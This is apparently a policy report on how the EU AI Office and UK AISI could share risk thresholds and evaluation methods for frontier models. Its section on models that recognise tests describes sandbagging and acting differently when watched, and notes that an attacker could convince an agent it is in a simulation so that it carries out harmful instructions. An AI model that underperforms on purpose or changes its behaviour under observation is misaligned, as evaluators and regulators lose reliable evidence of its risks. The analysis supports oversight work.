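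Some attempts failed because of errors in the test. One puzzle referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The puzzles could still be solved in other ways, but the scores may have understated what the models could do. The write-up is also inconsistent about which model did worse at high temperatures, with Model F given in the list of lessons and Model E in the detailed analysis.

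In a separate part of the exercise, led by Singapore, the teams tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two other AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and people checked their verdicts. The two judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 22% and 27% of tasks in Farsi, and on 25% and 52% of the Hindi tasks about sensitive information. The choice of judge matters little for a hacking puzzle, which has a definite solution, but it would matter much more in a test of harmful manipulation, where someone has to decide what counts as manipulative.

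Language also affected safety. One agent behaved safely in 60% of English tasks but 51% of French ones, while the other did so in 24% of English tasks and 35% of French ones. Even if AISI showed that Kestrel's safeguards worked in English, the AI Office would still need to know whether they worked in French.

### Common ground and differences in method

In February 2026 the network published eight points on which its members agreed, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should have a clear objective, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, check the quality of their results and state how uncertain they are. They should also report each evaluation separately, with the elicitation they used, and consider different languages and cultures. The EU is a member, so the AI Office and AISI already share these principles.

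Most of the eight points have a counterpart in Appendix 3, but the Code is stricter about elicitation. The network lets evaluators choose between testing a model's best performance and its performance in expected use, depending on their objective. The Code requires providers to match their elicitation to both likely misusers and the expected use. If AISI tested only what Kestrel could do with safeguards off, the results would cover only part of what the AI Office needs.

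AISI is more specific about how to run a test:

| Question | The Code | AISI's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which software? | None named; public standards and tools can help to show reproducibility | Inspect, which records messages and the use of tools in a standard form |
| How many attempts and tokens? | Enough for valid results | Stated for each test, such as ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens on the cyber range |
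| How should testers handle uncertainty? | Measure statistical significance and power | HiBayES, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each setting and its uncertainty |
| Who can test, and for how long? | Lists qualifications; normally at least 20 business days | No comparable rule among the network's eight points |

The AI Office used Inspect in the third exercise, so it could rerun an AISI test without first rewriting it for other software. Two testers using the same software can still get different results, because they choose the instructions, limits and scoring, but the shared software makes those choices easier to find.

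In July 2026 the network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance document for third-party evaluators, which builds on NIST AI 800-2, an earlier American guide (NAAIMES, 2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the document's subjects as choosing objectives and benchmarks, making evaluations comparable, improving elicitation, and running tests and keeping records.

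The guidance would help least with the risks that are hardest to measure. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) covers automated evaluations, which score each answer without direct human judgement. It therefore excludes trials that compare novices working with and without AI, which are some of the best evidence on biological weapons, and attempts by experts to attack a real browser with a model's help. The members plan further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

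Reproducibility can also conflict with secrecy. If AISI published every detail of a biology test, the details could help an attacker, and companies could train their models on the answers. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the Canadian institute favours openness about methods while withholding dangerous material. The Code's definition of reproducibility allows this, because evaluators can release the material securely to the AI Office instead of publishing it. AISI could share its practice networks in the same way, if its agreements with companies and national security rules allowed it.

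### Whether AISI could be the "independent external" evaluator

Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory must normally have independent external evaluators test its model before release, as well as testing it internally. According to the research organisation interface, mandatory outside assessment was arguably the most contentious measure during the drafting of the Code. If AISI's tests could fulfil this duty, companies would have less reason to regard British and European testing as two separate burdens. This would require four things to be true:

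1. AISI is independent of the provider.
2. AISI has the right qualifications.
3. AISI's tests cover the risk in question and meet the standards in Appendix 3.
4. The AI Office can learn the results while AISI keeps control over their publication.

The Code defines an independent external evaluator as a person or legal entity that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" and is free from the signatory's control when reaching conclusions. AISI is funded by the British government and answers to ministers, so it easily meets the financial and management parts. Because it is part of a government department, the legal entity would presumably be the department or the Crown, but this looks like a formality. The definition does not exclude governments or require an evaluator to be based in the EU.

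Operational dependence is a more serious worry, because AISI relies on companies for access to unreleased models. A company could punish an unwelcome finding by withholding its next model. However, every outside evaluator needs access from the provider, so a reading that disqualified AISI for this would disqualify every other one. Commercial testers also rely on the provider for their fees. AISI would still need suitable rules on conflicts of interest, especially since the Code's chairs note that AISI has hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of them might own shares in a former employer.

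AISI's qualifications are less open to doubt. Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, appropriate information security and, if they see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect them. AISI already tests frontier models and handles companies' confidential information. It also has access to national security information, which it counts among the benefits of state testing and which would be particularly useful for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

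Coverage is the main difficulty, because the duty applies to each systemic risk separately. Suppose AISI spends four weeks testing Kestrel's cyber ability and two days trying to defeat its safeguards against biological misuse. The cyber work could count if it met the standards in Appendix 3. The biological work would give some evidence about the safeguards but little about Kestrel's underlying ability. The provider would still need someone to test for manipulation and loss of control.

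A provider also cannot order a test from AISI, which chooses its own priorities. In its first year, AISI focused on systems likely to match or surpass the most capable ones, so a signatory with a less advanced model might not get a test. If AISI declined, the provider would have to look for other evaluators before it could rely on the Code's exception for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

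The Code's reporting rules would suit AISI fairly well. Providers must include evaluators' reports in the Model Report only as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication. AISI could therefore let the AI Office see a report that AISI did not want to publish. If AISI's terms prevented the provider from passing on the full report, the Office might have to rely on a shorter one. The provider would still have to report the relevant results and explain why it chose AISI.

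The Code also bars providers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission. This matters to AISI because its questions about weapons could reveal what the British government knows.

Under the Code's wording, AISI could serve as the external evaluator for the risks it tests properly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 already included a result from AISI's cyber range, so at least one company is willing to cite its work. The AI Office would still have to judge whether a test satisfies Appendix 3.5, and it could use the Commission's workshop on external evaluators as a starting point for guidance.

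Acceptance under Appendix 3.5 would mean only that Kestrel's provider had arranged an outside test, which is narrower than recognising AISI's verdicts. The AI Office could still disagree with the provider about whether the results made the risk acceptable.

### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Two institutes could therefore follow the same careful procedure and get the same misleading score.

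In the third joint exercise, described by Seah and colleagues, Singapore's team found that agents working in Hindi and English sometimes seemed to realise they were in a simulation. The agents' tools were imitations, which protected the outside world but made the tests less realistic. The team recommended more realistic designs and warned that an attacker could persuade an agent it was in a simulation so that it would carry out a harmful instruction.

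A model that recognises it is being tested might deliberately underperform on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. But it cannot complete a difficult attack without the necessary ability, so success is still good evidence of ability unless the model exploited a loophole. In a test of behaviour, such as whether a model obeys an order to shut down, good conduct is doubtful evidence because the model might behave differently when it believes the consequences are real.

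The Code's definition of deception includes sandbagging, where a model detects an evaluation and underperforms, and Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that minimise this risk. One technique is to train the model further on similar tasks. If a little training raised Kestrel's success rate from zero to 40%, its earlier failures would probably have understated its ability. Testers who can read the model's reasoning may also find remarks about being tested.

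The principles AISI published for the network are less explicit. They recommend realistic test conditions and checks such as reading transcripts, but none of the eight points covers deliberate underperformance. The two bodies could agree to accept a model's success once testers had ruled out loopholes, and its failure only with evidence that it had tried. For a behavioural test, they could require evidence that the model had no reason to think it was being tested.

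Suppose Kestrel failed all ten attempts on the practice network, but its reasoning in four of them described the network as artificial. Under such a rule, neither body would conclude from this result that Kestrel was below the threshold. The testers would have to make the network more realistic or train the model further, then try again.

A model might also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so clean transcripts would leave some doubt. AISI could just describe that doubt in its report, but Kestrel's provider would have to allow for it in the safety margin that the Code requires. The AI Office would then have to judge whether that margin was large enough.

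## Forms a shared set of definitions could take

Even if the AI Office and AISI agreed on a risk, a threshold and a test, they would still have to choose a document to put them in. Some documents would take a few months and bind nobody, while others would take years and could decide a court case. There are five main forms, one of which has a quick and a slow version:

| Form | Who could adopt it | Likely time | Effect in the EU | Effect in the UK |
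|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table translating one body's terms into the other's | Staff of the two bodies | A few months | None | None |
| One provider dossier with a common core and two annexes | Each provider, ideally on a template from the two bodies | A few months | Can serve as the framework or Model Report if it contains everything the Code requires | Voluntary information for AISI |
| AI Office guidance | The AI Office | A few months | Signatories have agreed to read the Code in line with it | None, unless AISI adopts the same text |
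| Revised Code | The Commission, after a new round of drafting | About a year | Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance | None, unless AISI adopts the same text |
| Technical standard | European or international standards bodies | Three years or more | Presumption of conformity, if it becomes a harmonised standard | Voluntary British standard |
| Mutual recognition | The Commission and the UK government | Unknown | One authority's finding replaces the other's | The same |

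Most of these times are guesses. The estimate for a revised Code is based on the first version, which took eleven months according to *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025), a brief co-written by an AI Office official in a personal capacity. The estimate for a standard is based on the AI Act's standards, which the Commission requested in May 2023. The forms can also coexist. For example, a provider could use a definition in its dossier while the standards bodies were still debating the wording.

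### What the Code already allows

A signatory could adopt a shared threshold without waiting for either body. Providers set their own tiers under Measure 4.1, so Kestrel's provider could copy an AISI definition into its framework and explain the change in the changelog. Measure 4.1 leaves more room for outside definitions than any other part of the Code, but a definition adopted this way would bind only the companies that chose to use it.

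A less direct route is Measure 2.1, under which signatories consider information from initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed. The Code mentions the International Network of AI Safety Institutes only as an example, so the Office could presumably endorse AISI separately. The measure concerns which risks to examine, but in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, signatories must also use this information when they model each risk and decide whether it is acceptable. An endorsed threshold could therefore influence that decision, although a signatory could still give reasons for preferring its own.

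The recital on international standards offers less. In it, signatories recognise only that they "may be able to rely on international standards" that cover the chapter's provisions. The recital does not define an international standard. A publication by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would surely count, but the standards that Burnham announced in November might not if governments agreed on them outside any standards body.

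The AI Act favours some alignment. It required the Code's drafters to take international approaches into account when they chose the four specified systemic risks, and a revised Code could cite the same provision to justify borrowing a definition from AISI.

### A translation table

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the two bodies write a "crosswalk" between the safety cases that the UK favours and the safety and security reports that the EU requires. They cite an example from Japan's AI safety institute. A crosswalk sets two vocabularies side by side and leaves both unchanged. It would be most useful with a column for what each translation loses, as in this illustration:

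| British usage | Nearest term in the Code | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Systemic risk tier | A tier must be measurable, and the provider must justify it to the AI Office |
| Safety case | Reasons for proceeding, in the Model Report | The Model Report must also contain test results and random samples |
| Security risk | Systemic risk | A systemic risk must affect the Union market and be specific to high-impact capabilities |

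Without the third column, a reader might assume that a model with a good safety case had also met the EU's reporting duties. Even with that column, the table would only help officials understand each other. They could not use it to settle whether Kestrel had reached a threshold, because each body would keep its own threshold.

The crosswalk is one of many suggestions in the brief by Thurnherr and colleagues, which dates from March 2025. They sort possible joint work into four levels of engagement. In collaboration, the two bodies solve a problem together. In coordination, each adapts its work to fit the other's. In communication, they exchange information without expecting the other to change anything. In separation, they act alone because of secrecy, cost or different priorities. Two rows of their table bear directly on shared definitions:

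| Level | Risk thresholds | Interpreting test results |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Research together how to measure risks and set thresholds | Recognise each other's results |
| Coordination | Align methods, so that each can recognise the other's measurements | Meet regularly to discuss interpretation |
| Communication | Share methods and research | Share interpretations |
| Separation | Set thresholds to suit domestic priorities and tolerance of risk | Interpret results separately where methods are uncertain |

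The two bodies could combine levels, for example by measuring risks the same way but setting different limits. Thurnherr and colleagues regard the limit as a political decision and suggest that the UK might want different thresholds for localised risks. Separate thresholds make sense for a risk that stays within one country, but the argument is less convincing for cyber attacks and biological weapons, because a model available in both markets would expose both to the same attackers.

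The brief proposes starting with a memorandum of understanding on evaluations. AISI could lead on new test methods, and the AI Office could focus on standardising tests and building them into regulation. When the brief appeared, AISI had tested 16 models and the AI Office none, so this division reflected what each could do. The Office has since tested models in the third joint exercise, which makes a more equal partnership possible.

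### One dossier with two annexes

A common dossier would move the work from the authorities to the provider. The provider would describe its model, tests and safeguards once, then attach an EU annex and a UK annex with whatever else each side needed.

OpenAI's framework for regulators already combines definitions from the Code and California's SB 53. The company did not need the Commission and California to agree on anything first.

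SB 53 could also give a shared definition some legal force in California because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, it penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework. A developer that wrote the shared limit into its framework would presumably risk a penalty for ignoring it. The developer would still be answering to Californian law, so California would not be accepting compliance with EU rules in place of its own. The risk of a penalty would also give the developer's lawyers a reason to keep strict thresholds out of the framework.

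With a dossier, the provider could also send the core to both authorities, so neither would have to ask the other for confidential information. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep what signatories send it confidential, and AISI has its own agreements with companies.

The Code allows for such a document. It specifies what a Model Report must contain but not much about how to lay it out, and signatories can refer to information they have already given the AI Office in another report. The provider could therefore submit the core once and refer back to it.

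But if every company designed its own core, the AI Office could compare companies no better than it can now. Campos (2025), the founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, complained in his talk *The EU Code of Practice* that companies almost never published the scenarios behind their thresholds, and argued that outsiders could hardly criticise the thresholds without them. The two bodies would therefore have to give every company a form with the same fields.

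### A cyber definition written as a form

The following form is illustrative, and neither body has proposed it. It uses the lowest cyber trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose, with the number of attempts fixed at 60.

| Field | Entry in the common core |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Criminals with a foothold in a company's network use the model to take over the rest, then demand a ransom |
| Actor | A criminal group able to run a ransomware operation, without state support |
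| Threshold | At least one full completion of AISI's 32-step practice network |
| Test protocol | 60 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, on the version with the fewest safeguards. Every model gets the same supporting software. Testers repeat any attempt that the model refuses, and read the transcripts for loopholes and signs that the model recognised the test |
| Release condition | The provider states whether it plans internal use, vetted customers, public access or downloadable weights |
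| Required response | Internal use: isolate the model and monitor it. Vetted customers: check identities and monitor use. Public access: train the model to refuse, and monitor use. Downloadable weights: justify the release even though users can remove the safeguards |

Suppose Kestrel's provider plans to offer public access. Testers run the 60 attempts, and Kestrel completes the network in 22 of them. One completion would have been enough to require safeguards, so the provider must monitor customers for misuse and train Kestrel to refuse such requests. If the provider later wanted to publish the weights of the same version, it could reuse the test result, but it would have to justify the release separately.

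The actor field affects both the test and the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues divide attackers into five tiers, from unskilled criminals who attack in large numbers to groups as capable as a state. The group in the form belongs to the middle tier. For a higher tier, the test would call for more elicitation, and identity checks would be less reliable.

Without the instruction to repeat refused attempts, testers could count refusals differently. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what its Astra model could do, because it assumed the model was able to help but unwilling. That choice was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it. But if Kestrel had refused two attempts and failed the other 58, it would have reached the threshold under OpenAI's rule but not under a rule that counted refusals as failures.

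The form would also need an expiry date. Anterola and colleagues say that a test used as an indicator of risk must be relevant to the harm, leave the best models room to improve, and have results that independent groups have repeated. AISI's network is clearly relevant, but it now does little to distinguish between the strongest models, and Anterola and colleagues noted in July 2026 that nobody had independently replicated the results. The two bodies could review the form every 12 months and add a second form for a higher threshold.

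The annexes would cover what differs between an authority that enforces a law and an institute that does not:

| Question | EU annex | UK annex |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the definition apply? | Cyber offence is a specified systemic risk, and the provider has adopted the threshold as a tier | AISI has chosen to test for it |
| What safety margin applies? | One that the provider justifies, such as 28 of the 32 steps in any attempt | None required; AISI reports how many steps the model completed |
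| What further evidence is needed? | Results with safeguards on, at least five random samples and available reports from outside evaluators | AISI's own results, with a classified supplement if necessary |
| When is it due? | By the day of release | Before release, if the provider agrees |
| What happens after a serious cyber breach? | A first report to the AI Office within five days | A voluntary report to AISI |
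| What if the provider does not cooperate? | The Commission can request information, evaluate the model and impose fines | AISI can inform ministers and publish what it knows |

When the threshold is a single completion, a provider cannot measure its safety margin in completions. It would have to use another measure, such as steps completed or success with a higher token limit. The figure of 28 steps is arbitrary, but the AI Office could at least compare it with other providers' figures.

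### Guidance, a revised Code and a global standard

The AI Office could issue shared definitions as guidance fairly quickly, as it did with its advice on marginal-risk clauses. It could present one definition as an example of an appropriate tier for cyber offence, and a signatory with a laxer tier would then have to explain the difference. AISI could help write the text and publish the same version under its own name. Each body could still change its own copy, so they would also need to agree on how to make changes together.

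A revised Code could make the form a minimum for every signatory. This would be slower, since more than 1,000 participants commented on the first version over four rounds. It would also be riskier, because a company that disliked the minimum might decline to sign. The Code's chairs wanted regular reviews, along with emergency updates that could take effect immediately in exceptional cases. An emergency update would suit a definition whose test had suddenly become useless.

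The chairs also called their chapter a possible starting point for global standards, and Campos made a fuller case for this in August 2025. He described the Code as a "kind of standard", while acknowledging that it is not one technically. He had three main reasons for thinking that it could work as one:

1. The Code sets goals and leaves companies some freedom over how to reach them. Each detailed measure serves a broader commitment, so a company that satisfies only the letter of a measure can still fall short.
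2. Many duties refer to the state of the art. If researchers develop a better method, the AI Office can ask companies to use it without amending the Code. Campos thought this could happen within eight to twelve months.
3. Companies take the Code seriously. Their representatives told him that it ranked far above voluntary promises such as the Seoul commitments.

The second reason matters most for shared definitions. If AISI developed a better cyber test, the AI Office could treat it as state of the art and expect signatories to use it, even without a signed agreement between the two bodies. This would work less well for a threshold, because research can show which test measures hacking ability more accurately but cannot by itself determine how much hacking ability society should accept.

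Campos's forecasts are less persuasive than his description of the text, because he was speaking a year before enforcement began and SaferAI works on the kind of risk modelling that the Code encourages. He expected the Code to do more to improve the best companies' methods than to restrain the worst companies, which might do as little as they could get away with. He said the EU would probably struggle to change that alone, but other major countries could help by enforcing the same rules. AISI could adopt the Code's definitions immediately, but it could not provide the enforcement Campos had in mind.

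Prović sees the Code mainly as a more formal version of ideas that governments and companies already shared. On this view, the UK could use the Code's definitions without importing foreign law, because British documents such as the 2023 list of practices helped shape the consensus behind them. This may make the definitions easier for British ministers to accept, but it does not solve the problem of enforcement.

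Martino Lena wants the next revision of the Code to include the public taxonomy she proposed in November 2026. The AI Office would use it to list the judgements providers must make that science alone cannot settle, such as how to count refusals. The taxonomy could follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Providers would record each decision and the principles behind it, and the Office could see which companies consistently made unusual decisions. Work on the taxonomy could begin with public documents, without waiting for companies to cooperate.

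Another of her examples is a decision that no test protocol covers. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model and relied mainly on its underlying alignment. A shared threshold would not have shown whether that was wise, but the taxonomy would at least let the AI Office compare the decision with what other companies did when their models became harder to monitor.

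The cyber form would fix the choices the two bodies agreed on, and the taxonomy would record the ones they left to providers. AISI could use the taxonomy's headings in its reports, because doing so requires no enforcement powers.

### A technical standard

The UK still takes part in European standards work. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC changed their membership rules after Brexit and confirmed the British Standards Institution (BSI) as a member from 1 January 2022 (BSI, 2021). British experts can join and chair the committees that write standards. The UK government's digital standards strategy, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), still lists BSI as the national member of both bodies and of ETSI, the third European standards body. BSI also represents the UK at ISO.

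The membership rules of CEN and CENELEC would help harmonisation, because every member must adopt European standards word for word and withdraw conflicting national ones (CEN-CENELEC, 2021). If they published a standard that defined severe cyber capability, BSI, as a member, would have to adopt the same definition and withdraw any British standard that conflicted with it. British companies could still ignore the definition, because standards are generally voluntary.

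However, the standards bodies do not appear to be working on a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, and even the work on high-risk AI systems is late. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) reports that the two bodies' technical boards agreed in October 2025 on exceptional measures to finish the high-risk standards by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts.

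CEN-CENELEC adopted a standard on quality management on 12 July 2026, about three years and two months after the Commission's request, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). If the Commission requested a standard for frontier models in January 2027 and the work took as long, CEN-CENELEC would adopt it in about March 2030, and the Commission would then review it. Any threshold based on AISI's practice network would probably be out of date by then.

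A standard would be better suited to things that change slowly, such as vocabulary, the fields of the form and the rules for reporting a test. The current threshold could go in a separate document that the two bodies update every year. That document would not carry the presumption of conformity, but it might stay current.

An international standard could reach more countries. Agreements between CEN and ISO allow CEN to adopt an ISO standard in full, and the European Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law. But the Commission found that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, an existing ISO standard for AI management systems, did not match the AI Act's requirements for quality management, so it asked for a new European standard. If AISI and its partners wanted the EU to adopt an international definition of severe cyber capability, they would have to write it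 to fit the Act.

Cyber security offers a more encouraging precedent. The UK government wrote a voluntary code of practice for securing AI systems, and ETSI drew on it for a European standard, EN 304 223, which British officials helped to shape. AISI could try the same route with its test procedures, although it is easier to agree on how to protect an AI system from attackers than on how dangerous a model may be.

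Prović raises a different concern, that standards bodies usually allow limited public input and can charge fees that exclude smaller participants. This would matter little for a rule about token limits but more for a threshold of acceptable risk, because most of the people who would bear the risk are not on standards committees.

### Mutual recognition

Mutual recognition would save the most work if it were possible. Thurnherr and colleagues list it as a form of collaboration, and Prović recommends it for assessments so that countries with different rules can learn from one another. Neither explains how one authority would have to treat another's findings.

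The nearest precedents are shared standards documents. According to BSI's 2021 statement, the UK's system of designated standards uses the same European and international standards that companies across Europe use to show compliance. A British manufacturer and a French one can therefore follow the same text, but each country's authorities decide whether the product complies, and the arrangement does not oblige a French inspector to accept a British inspector's conclusion.

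A similar arrangement for AI would start with measurements. If AISI tested Kestrel under the common form and recorded 22 completions in 60 attempts, the AI Office could accept that result and apply EU law to it. The provider could submit AISI's report with its own Model Report, so the two governments would not need a treaty. AISI could likewise accept a measurement by the AI Office if the provider passed it on.

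Even this would make some errors harder to find. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the two bodies should sometimes interpret the same results separately, because two interpretations can reveal a problem with an uncertain method. The institutes in the 2024 joint exercise found the software faults only because several of them had run the same test. The AI Office and AISI could recognise each other's routine tests but repeat a sample of them, along with every test whose result was close to a threshold.

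Recognising verdicts would be much harder. Governments may be unwilling to give up a decision about their own security, and AISI does not issue verdicts, so the AI Office would have no AISI decision on Kestrel to accept. Having AISI accept the AI Office's verdict would be no more useful, because Kestrel's provider does not need AISI's approval to release the model in the UK.

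## Legal, political and institutional obstacles

Even a well-worded shared definition could fail, because AISI sees unreleased models through companies' voluntary cooperation, whereas the AI Office can fine those companies. The more closely the two bodies work together, the more carefully a company has to consider whether AISI's test results might reach the AI Office.

### What a company would tell AISI

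If AISI asked Kestrel's provider for the model's full training records, the records would help the testers judge whether Kestrel had learnt to recognise tests, but they might also show that a manager had ignored a warning. If the AI Office obtained the records and found a breach, the provider could face a heavy fine. AISI cannot penalise a refusal, so the provider's lawyers would probably advise it to send as little as possible.

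Sharing test results is less of a problem. A signatory's Model Report must already contain every result relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, including unfavourable ones, so the AI Office would learn little new from AISI's results. The main concern is material that the report need not contain, such as informal conversations and internal messages. Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, also have more to lose from disclosure, because they never committed to handing over their results.

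The Code requires outside evaluation but lets the provider choose the evaluator, so a provider could instead give the work to a private tester that never talks to regulators. A common test protocol would make this less attractive, because any competent tester would have to run the same 60 attempts on the practice network and report them in the same way.

The best available solution is a written rule on who sends what to whom. AISI would not send the AI Office information about any named model. The provider would pass on AISI's report, and AISI would not share its notes or conversations. The Office could investigate in response to a worrying result, but it would have to use its existing powers to gather its own evidence for a fine.

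The rule would need an exception for emergencies. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that he could imagine safety warnings going even to China if a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The exception should certainly allow similar warnings to go to Brussels.

### Confidentiality law

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security interests. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it.

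Article 78 also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU, provided that a confidentiality agreement guarantees adequate protection. AISI might not qualify, because the British government has insisted since 2023 that the institute is not a regulator. Even with an agreement in place, the EU and the UK could disagree about whether AISI may receive confidential information. The regulator that the Commons business committee wants would fit the wording much better.

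In the UK, AISI has no statute of its own, so its agreements with companies and the general law determine what it may pass on. The common-law duty of confidence normally prevents it from disclosing a company's secrets without consent, unless the public interest justifies it. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials to make certain damaging disclosures without authority, for example about defence or intelligence. AISI can still share information when the company and ministers have approved it, but its staff cannot share files informally with officials in Brussels.

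Sharing information with the provider's consent is therefore the easiest route, and it fits the Code. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, signatories recognise that cooperation may involve agreements to share information about systemic risk, with protection for sensitive material. Kestrel's provider could sign one agreement specifying which documents both bodies would receive and how each could use them.

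Consent alone will not be enough to share intelligence. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) provides for sensitive reporting through Five Eyes, an alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that has no EU members. AISI could therefore explain to its Canadian counterpart why a biology test result was concerning, but might be able to give the AI Office only the score. Thurnherr and colleagues also point out that AISI and the AI Office have different relationships with defence agencies.

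### Redactions for national security

The Code's rules on redaction vary by document. A provider must give the AI Office its framework unredacted, and the Code states no exception. The provider may redact a Model Report only where national security laws that apply to the provider require this. It may leave out of a serious incident report anything that other EU law requires it to withhold.

The exception for Model Reports also covers laws outside the EU. An American provider might have to remove details under US law, and a provider that had taken part in a classified British test might have to do so under British law. According to CEPA, the US has run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026. The most important result about Kestrel's help with biological weapons could therefore be missing from its Model Report, and the AI Office would struggle to check whether the law required the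 omission.

This is a reason to keep secrets out of the shared definition and confine them to the test questions. The framework could then state the threshold in full, and AISI could report whether Kestrel had reached it without revealing the questions. The Code also accepts "proxy evaluations for classified materials", in which testers replace dangerous content with a harmless substitute. A proxy gives weaker evidence than the real test, so AISI would have to explain how closely the two matched. Security-cleared experts working for the AI Office could inspect some of the remaining secret material if the government that owned it agreed.

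### Testing before release, reporting at release

AISI tries to test a model before release, but a signatory does not have to submit its Model Report until the day of release. Suppose AISI tests Kestrel from 8 March to 2 April and the provider releases it on 5 April. If the AI Office allows the maximum delay of 15 business days, the full report arrives around 26 April, seven weeks after the tests began. The Office would have an interim report by then, but AISI and the provider might have spent weeks discussing whether Kestrel exceeded the shared threshold.

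The provider may also change Kestrel after AISI has finished testing it. A few days of extra training could raise its success rate, and the two authorities would then be applying one threshold to two different models. The tester should therefore record the exact version with each result and repeat a sample of the attempts on the version that customers get.

The Code allows providers to report before the day of release, which is only a deadline. Providers must notify the Commission when they have a model with systemic risk, so the AI Office normally knows about a model before its release. After each notification, the AI Office could ask whether AISI is testing the model and invite the provider to submit the results as soon as they are ready. Providers could refuse, but those that wanted to avoid regulatory problems at release would have some reason to agree.

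AISI may also develop a better test after a model's release. Under the Code, a material improvement in evaluation methods can be a reason to update a Model Report if it undermines the provider's case that the risks are acceptable. A new British test could therefore lead a provider to reassess a model already on sale in the EU.

### Staff

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to Soares. The Code's chairs had wanted 200 people working on the Act, including 100 in the safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, 24 fewer than the chairs wanted.

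AISI, which has no law to enforce, already had more than 100 technical staff. The chairs attributed its success to how it recruits. It hires quickly, pays technical staff much more than government normally does, and has its own head-hunters, who have travelled to California to meet candidates. The chairs warned that if the Commission kept its usual procedures, many of the best people would join bodies such as AISI instead.

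If the AI Office cannot repeat AISI's tests, it will have to take the results on trust, and will depend on AISI rather than work with it as an equal. It may also notice too late that a shared test has stopped working. The chairs observed that, because of urgent deadlines, nobody at the Office had the job of following frontier AI development, and they recommended a separate foresight unit.

Higher pay and faster hiring are the obvious ways to staff the AI Office, but the Commission would have to change its own rules to provide them. Staff exchanges, which the UK and Canada have agreed to explore, could start sooner. A few AI Office testers could learn a lot from six months at AISI. Shared definitions would also mean the Office did not have to design every test itself.

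### The number of providers

The chairs drafted the Code for 5 to 15 providers. The safety team has 38 people, which is between 2.5 and 7.6 per provider for that range. With 50 providers, it would have fewer than one person per provider.

The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations once applied to only a handful of models, but falling costs could bring many more companies into scope. As an illustration, suppose a company rents 10,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they would reach the threshold in about 29 days. At €2 per chip-hour, this would cost about €14 million, which is a lot for a start-up but not for a large bank or carmaker.

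The chairs cited an estimate of hundreds of models within a few years, but these might come from far fewer providers. Ten companies with 20 models each would be manageable, because one Model Report can cover closely linked models and a provider needs only one framework. It would be much harder to supervise fifty newcomers with one model each.

AISI chooses which models to test and has tested more than 30, according to CEPA. If hundreds of models came within the EU's rules, the shared definitions would mostly apply to models that AISI had never tested. Small and medium-sized companies may also give less detail in their Model Reports, so the AI Office would often have less to compare.

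The chairs suggested several remedies, including a higher compute threshold, a faster way for providers to contest their status, and criteria based on capability. Capability criteria would help harmonisation most, because AISI could use them too. A simple screening test could identify the models that needed the full shared protocol. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems right for the full protocol, as long as the Office still screens the others, because criminals could also misuse a capable model from a little-known company.

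### Pressure from Washington

Most of the leading models come from American companies, so the US government can make cooperation difficult for both bodies. It has opposed European AI rules for some time. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance called for an international regime that "fosters AI technology rather than strangles it" (Chatham House, *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics*, 2025).

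The dispute had become more heated by the time the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to Soares, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price" when it announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a separate competition law. Fortune (2026) reported billions of euros in EU fines on large technology companies in the week before enforcement began. If the AI Office fined an American provider for ignoring a threshold that AISI had helped to write, the UK could be drawn into the dispute.

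The UK has reason to avoid that, because AISI depends on access to American models. Bradley told CEPA that AISI's partnership with the US government was "very robust". But according to The Indian Express, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, which suggests the partnership is less secure than he thought.

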